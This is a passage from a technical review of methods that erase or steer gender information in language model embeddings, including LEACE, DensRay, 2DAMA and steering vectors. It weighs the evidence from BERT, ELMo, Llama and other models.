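*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measured how accurately a neural network could predict gender from embeddings after LEACE had removed the difference between the genders' mean vectors. On static GloVe vectors, the network was 96.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. On BERT's vectors for biographies, the removal barely lowered its accuracy, from 99.4% to 98.6%.

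The GloVe figure again uses projection onto a gender direction to label words as female or male, so the network is recovering roughly what the removal deleted. The result shows that the remaining dimensions predict a word's gender association, but it is weak evidence about words like "mother" and "father". The BERT figure does not have this problem because its labels describe the people in the biographies and do not come from the embedding.

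### Removing most of the embedding

To hide gender from nonlinear classifiers, Saillenfest and Lemberger look for a projection after which the female and male vectors have the same distribution, not just the same average. Their method works as follows:

1. Delete the mean difference.
2. Choose how many dimensions to keep.
3. Train an orthogonal projection onto that many dimensions to minimise a measure of the difference between the two distributions. The measure is zero only if the distributions are identical.

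On GloVe, the method had to remove 175 of the 300 dimensions to bring the network's accuracy down to 51.8%. The correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. BERT's biographies required a larger cut:

| Dimensions removed | Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 1 (LEACE) | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
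| 68 | 700 | 93.7% | 78.5% |
| 268 | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 518 | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 718 | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Keeping few dimensions does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy for gender, since even a linear probe can read gender from 28 random directions with 95.4% accuracy. The dimensions that the projection keeps must contain unusually little gender information. However, the projection also loses much of the information about professions. Professions can be identified from its 50 dimensions only about as accurately as from those 28 random directions, where accuracy was 53.4%.

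Gender does not necessarily occupy 718 dimensions of BERT. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes a similar point about methods such as INLP, which delete one classifier's direction after another. The number of directions deleted depends on the method and the coordinates as well as the concept. Stretching or skewing the space can change that number without changing what information a linear classifier could extract.

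Newer results also suggest that many of the 718 dimensions contain mostly information other than gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaced the projection with a neural network that compresses each vector into a code. A second network reconstructs the original vector from the code and the gender label. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises any statistical dependence between the code and gender. Because the second network gets the label separately, the code does not need to contain it.

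On BERT's embeddings of biographies, the new method reduced accuracy for gender to about 56% and kept accuracy for profession at about 74%. When Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection reduced accuracy for gender to a similar level, accuracy for profession was 65.5%. The new method also worked on larger generative models. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, accuracy was about 57% for gender and 76% for profession.

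Simai and colleagues prove that no classifier can recover gender from the code if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender. Training on real data does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, which cannot be true of biographies in which the share of women varies by profession. The evidence that gender has been removed is therefore still that particular classifiers failed to find it.

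### How to avoid reading too much into a probe

A probe can also score well by memorising its training words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict these labels from ELMo's embeddings. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

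For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The network could learn almost any labelling of the same words, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

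The check matters most for gender when the same words appear in training and testing. A probe trained on a thousand sentences containing "she" and "uncle" can memorise which words are female. It cannot do this with new words, whose random labels are unpredictable. Gonen and Goldberg tested their classifier on words absent from its training data, and An and colleagues did the same with names, so memorising words cannot explain those results.

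Control tasks also have a weakness, because success on them does not come from the probe alone. The random label depends only on the word's identity, which embeddings contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that uses a language model's own prompting mechanism. The probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

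Another check is how hard it is to extract gender with a probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure this by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to encode the gender labels with the probe's help. For 100,000 biographies, the labels take about 100 kilobits to encode without the embeddings, 2.7 kilobits with BERT's original vectors, and 15.7 kilobits after LEACE. By this measure, deleting one direction made gender almost six times as hard to extract, although the neural network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

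## Removing a gender direction at every layer

In most of the removal experiments described so far, researchers edited vectors that a model had already computed. Removing gender from a running model is harder because each layer computes new vectors from the edited ones. Gender information that remains after the edit can reappear along other directions in the next layer. Researchers have therefore tried removing a direction at every layer of BERT. One method finds each layer's direction after removing those of the earlier layers, while another finds all the directions in the unaltered model.

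### Why a removal changes the next layer's direction

Suppose the difference between "she" and "he" at some layer is (3, 1), and a researcher removes the first axis, leaving (0, 1). Suppose also that the next layer turns any difference (x, y) into (x, x + 2y). Real layers are nonlinear, but they act roughly linearly on small differences.

In the unaltered model, the difference at the next layer is (3, 5). After the removal it is (0, 2), which points 31 degrees away from (3, 5). If the researcher then removes the direction of (3, 5), the remaining difference is (−0.88, 0.53), about half as long as (0, 2). Recomputing the direction from (0, 2) and removing that instead would eliminate the whole difference.

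### Finding the directions one after another

Bhardwaj and colleagues recompute the direction at each step. Their Algorithm 1 uses the female and male versions of the passage from their separate analysis of each layer:

1. Run both versions through BERT's input stage and subtract the vectors of one from those of the other.
2. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component as the direction for layer 0.
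3. Remove this direction from the vectors of both versions.
4. Feed the edited vectors to the next layer, subtract again and keep the first component of the new differences.
5. Remove it and continue in the same way up to layer 12.

This gives 13 directions. When the altered BERT processes new text, it removes each level's stored direction from every token's vector before passing the vectors on.

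In the unaltered model, the first components of later layers resemble that of layer 0. With Algorithm 1, the resemblance drops sharply. This is expected because each transformer layer adds its output to a copy of its input, and a direction missing from the input is missing from the copy too. The drop also raises doubt about whether the later directions represent gender, since PCA always returns a first component, even when gender accounts for little of what is left. Bhardwaj and colleagues report separability scores only for directions from the unaltered model, so the scores don't show whether the later directions from Algorithm 1 still separate female from male words.

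### Emotion scores before and after removal

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the altered model mainly on emotion in tweets. They trained five small neural networks, or regressors, on BERT's vectors while keeping BERT's weights fixed. Four of the regressors each predict the intensity of one emotion (joy, fear, sadness or anger), and the fifth predicts how positive a tweet's sentiment is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Each regressor receives only the vector for the marker added to the start of every BERT input.

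The researchers then tested for gender bias using template sentences such as "Jasmine feels angry" and "Alan feels angry". Seven templates, 20 emotion words and 11 comparisons between a female and a male version give 1,540 pairs of scores. Ten of the 11 comparisons use phrases such as "my mother" and "my father", and the last compares the average score for 20 female names with the average for 20 male names. The sentiment regressor produces all 1,540 pairs, while each emotion regressor produces only the 385 pairs for its own emotion.

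The paper reports two gaps for each regressor. One is the average difference among pairs in which the female version scores higher, and the other is the average among pairs in which the male version does. These are the results for the emotion regressors at BERT's last layer, before and after removal:

| Emotion | Pairs with female higher | Average gap in those pairs | Pairs with male higher | Average gap in those pairs |
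|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 → 197 | 0.040 → 0.014 | 291 → 177 | 0.040 → 0.014 |
| Fear | 177 → 175 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 204 → 199 | 0.024 → 0.016 |
| Sadness | 339 → 243 | 0.038 → 0.018 | 44 → 128 | 0.014 → 0.010 |
| Anger | 18 → 161 | 0.007 → 0.012 | 366 → 212 | 0.032 → 0.015 |

Seven of the eight gaps shrank, but the female gap for anger grew by 63.5%. That gap was originally an average over only 18 pairs, because the male version scored higher in almost all the others. After removal, the female version scored higher in 161 pairs, so the two averages describe largely different sentences. When the gaps are weighted by the number of pairs, the anger regressor scored male versions 0.030 higher than female ones on average before removal and only 0.003 higher after. The sadness regressor scored female versions 0.032 higher before removal and 0.008 higher after.

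All eight gaps for the sentiment regressor also shrank at the last layer, by about 40% to 63%. At layer 11, however, five of 16 gaps grew. As with anger, each of these was for the gender that originally had the higher score less often.

The regressors did their original task about as well as before. The correlation between predicted and true scores changed by at most 0.012 at the last layer (for fear, from 0.581 to 0.593) and by at most 0.023 at layer 11.

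### How strong this evidence is

The significance tests are hard to interpret. The paper reports p ≤ 0.05 for only five of the 16 comparisons between female and male scores in the unaltered model, across both layers. For the other 11 it reports p ≤ 0.20, which is not usually enough to rule out chance, though some individual values may be lower because one bound often covers several emotions. After removal, all the p-values are at least 0.70.

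These p-values do not fit well with the counts. After removal, the sadness regressor still scored the female version higher in 243 pairs and the male version higher in 128. A paired test, which the authors say they used, should rarely give a p-value as high as 0.70 for such an uneven split. If the test ignored the pairing, differences between sentences could have hidden a gender gap both before and after removal. Either way, the high p-values are poor evidence that the bias is gone.

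The direction of the bias also depended on the layer. In the unaltered model, the joy regressor favoured male versions at layer 12 but female versions at layer 11, and the sentiment regressor did the same for every emotion. The paper describes only one regressor for each task and layer, with no repeat runs, so part of the bias may come from how the individual regressor was trained rather than from BERT.

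Bhardwaj and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison. They trained new regressors for the altered BERT, and these might have had smaller gaps for reasons unrelated to gender. Removing 13 random directions instead would have shown how much of the reduction depends on the choice of direction.

A second test, on gender classification, has the same weakness. The researchers retrained their neural gender classifiers on vectors from the altered BERT, and accuracy fell sharply. At the deeper layers, the classifiers did worse than the network that saw only word pieces. The researchers conclude that the directions they removed are close to the true gender directions.

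That conclusion is plausible, but the low accuracy also suggests wider damage. Removing the direction apparently made even the clues in a word's spelling harder to use. After the removal, a network that had to label every word female or male labelled 71.9% of neutral words male at the last layer, down from 85.4%. This is closer to the 50% expected from guessing, which could mean that the vectors contained less gender information or that they had become noisier.

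The result also looks stronger than that of removing a single direction from BERT's vectors for biographies, after which a neural network could still predict gender with 98.6% accuracy. But the classifier in the biographies test had several advantages, including many more training examples than the 444 words used here. A biography also contains many clues to gender, while a single word may contain only one.

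### DensRay and the difference between averages

Liang, Dufter and Schütze also remove one direction per layer, but they compute all the directions in advance from the unaltered model (*Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, 2020). They find each direction with DensRay, a method that Dufter and Schütze developed for static embeddings (*Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, 2019).

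DensRay needs a set of vectors labelled female or male, but not matched pairs. It compares every vector with every other and looks for the unit vector q that maximises

α₁ Σ (q · (x − y))² − α₂ Σ (q · (x − y))²

The first sum runs over all pairs x and y of different genders, and the second over all pairs of the same gender. The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two sums. A good direction keeps women's and men's words far apart and words of the same gender close together. Liang and colleagues reverse these two aims in their description, but their formula is correct on this point.

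The objective equals qᵀAq, where A is a matrix built from the differences x − y. The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, so DensRay has an exact solution without a step-by-step search. The other eigenvectors, in order of their eigenvalues, can serve as further gender dimensions.

Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of female and male vectors and set both weights to 0.5. With these settings, DensRay finds exactly the mean-difference direction. Let d be the difference between the female and male averages, let n be the number of vectors of each gender, and let v be the variance of the female projections onto q plus that of the male ones. Counting each pair in both orders:

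1. The sum over pairs of different genders is 2n²[(q · d)² + v].
2. The sum over pairs of the same gender is 2n²v.
3. Half the first sum minus half the second is n²(q · d)².

The spread within each gender cancels, leaving only the difference between the averages, d, so the objective is largest when the direction q points along d. According to the theorem behind LEACE, this direction must be removed to hide gender from linear classifiers. But once Liang and colleagues edit one layer, the averages at the next layer change, and the stored direction no longer matches the difference between them.

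Dufter and Schütze's results fit this account. When they used DensRay to predict how positive or concrete unseen words were, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.581 with the true scores, compared with 0.618 for a linear support vector machine. The better direction for predicting a property is not necessarily the better one to remove, as in the earlier comparison between discriminant and mean-difference directions.

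### The he/she gap in 320 occupation sentences

To find the directions for BERT base, Liang and colleagues collected 5,000 occurrences of 23 female and 23 male family words from Wikipedia. They then removed each layer's direction from every token in layers 1 to 12, leaving the input stage unchanged.

They tested the altered model by having it fill the blank in sentences of the form "___ is a professor", with 320 occupations. For each sentence, they took the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities of "he" and "she". The average fell from 1.98 to 0.36, which means the likelier pronoun was typically about seven times as probable as the other before removal and about 1.4 times as probable after. For "professor", the probability of "he" fell from 84% to 53%, and that of "she" rose from 13% to 37%.

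The standard deviation of the difference across occupations also fell, from 1.39 to 0.07, so the model's preference for one pronoun was almost equally weak for all of them. The difference is measured without its sign, so these figures do not show which pronoun the model preferred for each occupation. For "dancer", it still preferred "she", by 52% to 42%.

| BERT base | Average he/she gap | Probability of "he" plus "she" | Perplexity |
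|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 85% | 3.77 |
| DensRay | 0.36 | 86% | 3.81 |
| First component of gendered words | 0.42 | 77% | 3.95 |
| Conceptor | 0.68 | 28% | 4.46 |

DensRay barely raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts words in ordinary text, and the average score on a set of language tasks fell only from 70.78 to 70.75. The second method in the comparison runs PCA on the vectors of female and male words together, without using their labels, so it works only if gender is the main way those words vary. The conceptor shrinks many directions by different amounts. Liang and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, because applying it to every layer badly damaged the model. Even when applied only there, it made BERT much less likely to predict any pronoun.

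The he/she test is more direct than the emotion test because it measures the model's own predictions, without a newly trained classifier. Perplexity stayed stable, so the model still works. But Liang and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison either, so their study does not rule out that doing so would also close most of the gap, although that would be surprising.

All 320 sentences also have the same form. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that large language models that seemed fair in simple tests of hiring decisions showed race and gender biases of up to 12% once the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. That finding is not about directions removed from BERT, but it is a reason to be cautious about success on a single template.

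Results were less favourable on association tests, in which a score of zero means no difference between the genders. On the sentence version of the maths and arts test in BERT large, DensRay moved the score from 0.38 to −0.73. This association is almost twice as strong as the original and runs in the opposite direction. The paper reports no significant bias (p = 0.99) because its one-sided test cannot detect a reversed association.

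Removing directions computed from English words also had some effect on Chinese. Liang and colleagues computed the directions in a multilingual version of BERT and tested their removal on 302 Chinese occupation sentences. The gap between the pronouns for "he" and "she" fell from 1.39 to 1.22, a much smaller change than in the English-only model. The combined probability of the two pronouns also fell from 31% to 17%, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model.

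### Why a second dimension did not help

Liang and colleagues also tried removing more than one DensRay dimension per layer, which made the model worse without reducing the gap further. The mathematics of DensRay predicts this result however many dimensions gender occupies in BERT, so it does not show that gender occupies only one. With equal groups and equal weights, the matrix A depends only on d, so every eigenvalue but the first is zero. The second "gender dimension" is then an arbitrary direction at right angles to the first, and removing it deletes some other information without making the averages any more alike.

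A fairer test would look for a second direction in the altered model, or in different words, such as names. If the groups were unequal in size, the spread within each gender would no longer cancel, and the other eigenvalues could be nonzero. Those extra directions might still reflect differences in spread rather than a second kind of gender.

The researchers also tried replacing the projection with the average from the training words, rescaling it, and replacing it with a small random number, instead of setting it to zero. None of these worked well, though the paper gives no figures. The poor result with the average is surprising, since any fixed value removes the differences between tokens along the direction. One possible reason is that the average came from gendered words and may be unusual for other tokens. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* describes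 a more general edit that moves the projection to a chosen value. Zero is one possible choice, but not necessarily a neutral one, because all the vectors in a layer share an offset.

### Which layers and attention heads matter

Removing the direction at a single layer of BERT base reduced the he/she gap most when that layer was one of layers 7 to 10. Liang and colleagues conclude that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers. Another explanation is that later layers can rebuild the distinction from whatever remains, and ten layers follow a removal at layer 2 but only three follow one at layer 9. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

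*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) removes a gender direction from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text, at layer 16, where the female signal is strongest. The paper similarly presents the removal as a test of whether the signal affects the output, not as evidence of where later layers suppress it, and does not claim to have reduced bias.

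Liang and colleagues then applied DensRay to BERT base's 144 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, one at a time. The he/she gap was between 1.0 and 1.4 whichever head they edited, so no single head stood out as responsible for gender. But the unaltered model's gap was 1.98, which would mean that editing any one head removes at least 29% of the gap. This is puzzling, and the single-head experiment may have had a different baseline, which the paper does not give.

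A small group of heads might be responsible even if no single head is, since one head can compensate for the loss of another. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes four dimensions from the output of each of several chosen heads. It contrasts this with switching a head off completely, which would also remove its other functions, such as helping the model track pronouns.

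### Removing gender only at the first layer

Editing more layers does not always work better. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, compared removal at different layers and, unlike the BERT studies, included random directions. In their test, a model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman ate a bagel", so the correct label is neutral. They made over two million such pairs from 164 occupations and counted any departure from neutral as bias.

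The first of ELMo's three layers gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and the other two add context. In one experiment, the researchers removed a gender direction from all three layers. In another, they removed the difference between "he" and "she" from the first layer only. They also tried removal at BERT's input stage. In each case, the table compares the result with the average for several random directions:

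| Model and removal | Average probability of neutral | Pairs labelled neutral | Pairs with neutral above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, none | 41.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |
| ELMo, gender, all layers | 42.3% | 41.9% | 7.9% |
| ELMo, random, all layers | 42.8% | 41.2% | 11.5% |
| ELMo, gender, first layer | 48.8% | 50.2% | 36.4% |
| ELMo, random, first layer | 41.4% | 40.2% | 6.2% |
| BERT, none | 42.1% | 39.7% | 20.9% |
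| BERT, gender, testing only | 39.6% | 37.1% | 16.7% |
| BERT, gender, training and testing | 51.6% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| BERT, random, training and testing | 33.8% | 29.6% | 16.8% |

In ELMo, removing the gender direction from all the layers did no better than removing random directions, while removing it from the first layer alone clearly worked. The order of the steps may explain this difference better than the number of layers. In the all-layer experiment, Dev and colleagues edited the vectors after ELMo had computed all of them, so the second and third layers had already used the full gender information. In the first-layer experiment, they edited the first layer's vectors before ELMo computed the other layers from them. Both BERT methods pass each edited layer on to the next, so the poor all-layer result in ELMo is not direct evidence against them.

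With BERT, removing the direction worked only when the researchers did it during both task training and testing. Removing it only during testing made the model slightly less neutral. Liang and colleagues, however, reduced the he/she gap without further training. They removed directions from all 12 layers rather than from the input, and they measured pronoun predictions rather than inferences about sentences, so several differences could explain the contrasting results.

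Dev and colleagues describe the effect of removing random directions from BERT as negligible, but removing them in both training and testing lowered the average probability of neutral by 8.3 percentage points. Removing the gender direction raised it by 9.5. The opposite signs support the choice of the gender direction, but the similar sizes show that retraining with any direction removed can shift this measure considerably. The same might be true of the retrained emotion regressors.

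### Fine-tuning the model instead

In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned BERT and four similar models so that occupation words would no longer carry gender. This method changes the model's weights instead of deleting a direction. They averaged each gendered word's vectors at each layer over many sentences, then trained the model to shrink the squared dot product between these averages and the vectors of words such as "doctor" and "nurse". A second part of the training objective keeps the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to their original values, so that "she" and "he" can keep their meanings.

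Kaneko and Bollegala's training goes further than removing a gender direction. If "nurse" has no component along the difference between "she" and "he", its dot products with the two words are equal. The training pushes both dot products to zero, so it also penalises anything else that "nurse" has in common with "she" and "he", including the offset that all vectors share.

Training on all layers left less bias than training on only the first or the last. On the association test for careers and family, the average score over BERT's layers was 0.44 after training on all layers, 0.52 after training on only the first and 0.56 after training on only the last. These figures are consistent with Liang and colleagues' decision to edit every layer, though here the edit changes the weights.

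Kaneko and Bollegala did not compare fine-tuning with the removal of a direction at every layer. But they used the same BERT model and the same three sentence association tests as Liang and colleagues, and the scores for the original model are almost identical in the two papers. This allows a rough comparison:

| BERT base | Careers and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
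| Original | 1.04 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.81 |
| DensRay at every layer | 0.36 | −0.47 | 0.41 |
| First component of gendered words at every layer | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on all layers | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning with random words | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning did worse than DensRay on two of the three tests, and the simple first component did best on all three. The last row shows results with words drawn at random from the combined gendered and stereotyped lists. These random words brought the score closer to zero than the proper version did on two of the tests, so association tests are a weak basis for choosing between the methods.

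Kaneko and Bollegala compared fine-tuning with Dev and colleagues' method of removing the gender direction at the input stage. On inference pairs about occupations, the average probability of the "neutral" label was 82.3% for the original model, 85.5% after removal and 87.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with random words gave 85.8%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning did not depend on choosing the right words.

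Fine-tuning also made some models worse at language tasks. BERT's average score across five tasks fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5. Fine-tuning with random words caused similar drops, so they probably came from the training procedure rather than from removing gender information.

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to continue the model's original training on text in which female and male words appear in the same contexts. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that this lowered BERT base's he/she bias score from 1.27 to 0.08 without harming its performance on other tasks. The score is based on the model's predictions for a hidden word, as in Liang and colleagues' test, but the two scales differ, so the scores can't be used to judge which method works better.

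### Erasing stereotypes from Llama

All the methods that remove a gender direction from every token delete gender from "king" and "she" as well as from "nurse". This is a problem because a model should be able to continue "The nurse laughed because" with either pronoun, but should still continue "The king laughed because" with "he". Neither Bhardwaj and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether their altered models can make this distinction.

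In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) adapt LEACE to edit the weights of generative models. Their method, 2DAMA, changes the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, in roughly the upper-middle third of the layers (26 to 37 in Llama 2 13B). They identify stereotypes from prompts about 219 professions, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and factual gender from 13 pairs such as king and queen. 2DAMA erases the dimensions related to stereotypes but keeps those with a strong enough link to factual gender.

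To measure the result, they estimate how much a word's stereotype and its factual gender each affect the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she":

| Model | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 | 19.68 |
| Erasure without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 19.67 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 19.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.311 | 21.28 |
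| Erasure without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 | 23.81 |
| 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 23.66 |

2DAMA halved the effect of stereotypes in the larger model but also removed about a third of the effect of factual gender. Protecting factual gender reduced this loss but left slightly more stereotype. In the smaller model, the protection made less difference, and perplexity rose by 11%. Much of the bias remained on a test of which person a pronoun refers to, where the 13B model's accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences fell from 35.0 to 27.0 points.

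2DAMA erased between 304 and 782 dimensions in each edited layer of the 13B Llama model, while erasing one per layer in BERT was enough to greatly reduce the he/she gap. LEACE erases at most one dimension when the label has only two values, but 2DAMA uses a vector as the label for each prompt, namely the layer output that would make the gendered word most likely. These vectors differ between prompts in many ways, and 2DAMA erases nearly every dimension that correlates with them. The number of erased dimensions therefore depends on how varied the prompts are and does not measure how many dimensions gender occupies in Llama.

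Within these layers, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that factual gender was concentrated in a few strongly related dimensions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over many. The two still overlapped. 2DAMA left only 12 to 22 stereotype-related dimensions intact per layer, and erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes along with 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

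## Changing a model's output by moving along the direction

A direction can separate female from male words perfectly even if the model never uses it. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses the direction. A researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's embeddings while it runs, then checks whether the output changes. Removing a direction only deletes the gender difference along it, whereas steering can push an embedding towards either gender by any amount.

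Suppose a layer stores a word's gender twice, as (y, y, 0), where y is 1 for female words and −1 for male ones, and the next layer uses only the sum of the second and third coordinates. A threshold on the first coordinate sorts every word correctly, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. The third coordinate is the same for every word, yet adding 2 to it changes a male word's sum from −1 to 1, the value for a female word. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model uses that direction in ordinary text only if its embeddings of that text vary along it.

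### Directions that read gender and directions that change it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things researchers mean when they call a concept "linear". The first is that differences between words are parallel, so that "woman" differs from "man" in the same way "queen" differs from "king". The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from an embedding. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. For example, adding a male-to-female vector to the embedding of "He is the" should make "queen" more likely as the next word, relative to "king".

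The last step of a generative model connects reading to changing. The model has a vector x for the text so far and an output vector u for each word in its vocabulary. It gives each word a probability proportional to the exponential of x · u, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king", u_queen − u_king, is a direction along which gender can be measured in x. Adding a vector v to x changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (u_queen − u_king), so any v for which this product is positive raises those odds. Most of these vectors also change the output in other ways.

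Suppose the dot product of x with (1, 0) gives the log odds that the next word is female, and the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) gives the log odds that it is French rather than English. Adding (1, 0) to x raises the log odds of a female word by 1, but it also raises the log odds of a French word by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead still raises the log odds of a female word by 1 but leaves the log odds of a French word unchanged, because 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. So the best direction for measuring gender is not the best one for changing gender alone.

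Park and colleagues convert a reading direction into a steering direction by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors. The formula resembles that of the discriminant direction, S⁻¹d, but this covariance matrix describes the whole vocabulary. The conversion relies on an estimate of which concepts, such as gender and language, can vary independently. In experiments with Llama 2, differences between matched words were more parallel to their concept's direction than differences between random pairs were.

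*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the derivation applies only to the final layer. At earlier layers, nonlinear steps separate the embedding from the output, so researchers must test which directions work. The choice of words is also a problem. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards, so this pair alone cannot isolate gender.

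### Building a gender vector from the model's own answers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, find a steering vector without labelling any text as female or male. They use the model's own predictions instead:

1. Give the model a sentence about a person, ask which gender the sentence describes, and start the answer with words such as "The gender described is". ChatGPT wrote the sentences, using adjectives that people associate with women or men.
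2. Compute a disparity score, s = P(female) − P(male). P(female) is the total probability that the next token is one of a list of words such as "female", "she" and "woman", and P(male) uses the corresponding male words.
3. Call a prompt female if s is above 0.05, male if it is below −0.05, and neutral otherwise. Sample 800 female and 800 male prompts.
4. At each layer, take the embedding of each prompt's last token and subtract the average for the neutral prompts.
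5. Average the female embeddings, weighting each by its score, so that a prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Do the same for the male embeddings, using the size of the score. Scale both averages to length one and subtract the male from the female. This gives one candidate vector per layer.
6. Test each candidate on new prompts and keep the one with the lowest error, ignoring the 5% of layers closest to the output.

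A candidate makes an error when a prompt's projection and its disparity score have opposite signs. The total error is

√[(1/n) Σ s²]

where the sum covers only the prompts with errors and n is the number of all prompts. A mistake on a prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 81 times as much to the sum as a mistake on one with 0.1. The rule therefore favours a layer that gets the clearest cases right, but it ignores how far each projection lies from zero.

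The plain mean difference gives every prompt the same weight and does not use the neutral prompts. Subtracting the neutral average from both groups matters here because each group's average is then scaled to length 1 before one is subtracted from the other. Without the scaling, the neutral average would cancel. Suppose the female average is (4, 3) and the male average is (−1, 0), both measured from the neutral average. Their plain difference, (5, 3), comes mostly from the female prompts. Scaling them first gives (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and the difference between these, (1.8, 0.6), gives both groups equal influence. This could help with a problem that Cyberey and colleagues found in Qwen-7B, where the mean difference placed some male prompts on the female side.

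### How well the vectors work in eight models

To reduce bias, Cyberey and colleagues subtract each token's projection onto the chosen vector at a single layer. They measure bias as the root mean square of the disparity scores, which is 0 if the model never favours either gender and 1 if it is always certain. The correlations in this table are between the projections and the disparity scores on new prompts:

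| Model | Bias before | Correlation, mean difference | Bias after, mean difference | Correlation, weighted vector | Bias after, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
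| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector reduced the score more than the mean difference did in six models, by the same amount in one, and slightly less in Ministral. It was also less sensitive to the threshold for calling a prompt neutral. Moving this threshold between 0.01 and 0.3 changed the final score by less than 0.05 in every model with the weighted vector, whereas with the mean difference the score varied by 0.1 in Llama-3.1.

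These vectors clearly change the models' output, but calling the score "bias" is misleading because only half of the sentences had their gendered words replaced with neutral ones. If a sentence still contains "she", the right answer to the question is "female", and a score near zero means the model no longer gives that answer. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from removing correct information, as happens when researchers remove a gender direction from "king" as well as "nurse".

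The vectors may also be partly specific to the question. They come from the token just before the model names a gender, and in Llama-3.1 the chosen layer is 25 of 32. A vector from that position could represent "the next word is *female*" as well as "this person is a woman". Tests on other tasks help distinguish these possibilities, and Cyberey and colleagues ran two such tests with Qwen-1.8B.

In one new task, the model had to choose a pronoun for sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." The projections had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for female over male pronouns, so the vector carries over to this task. However, most sentences had projections above zero, even when the model preferred a male pronoun, and subtracting the projection corrected the male preferences too little. Subtracting 1.5 times the projection did not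 help, but moving the zero point to the average of a third of the task's sentences did. Subtracting twice the projection then roughly reversed the model's preferences, as expected if the vector controls them.

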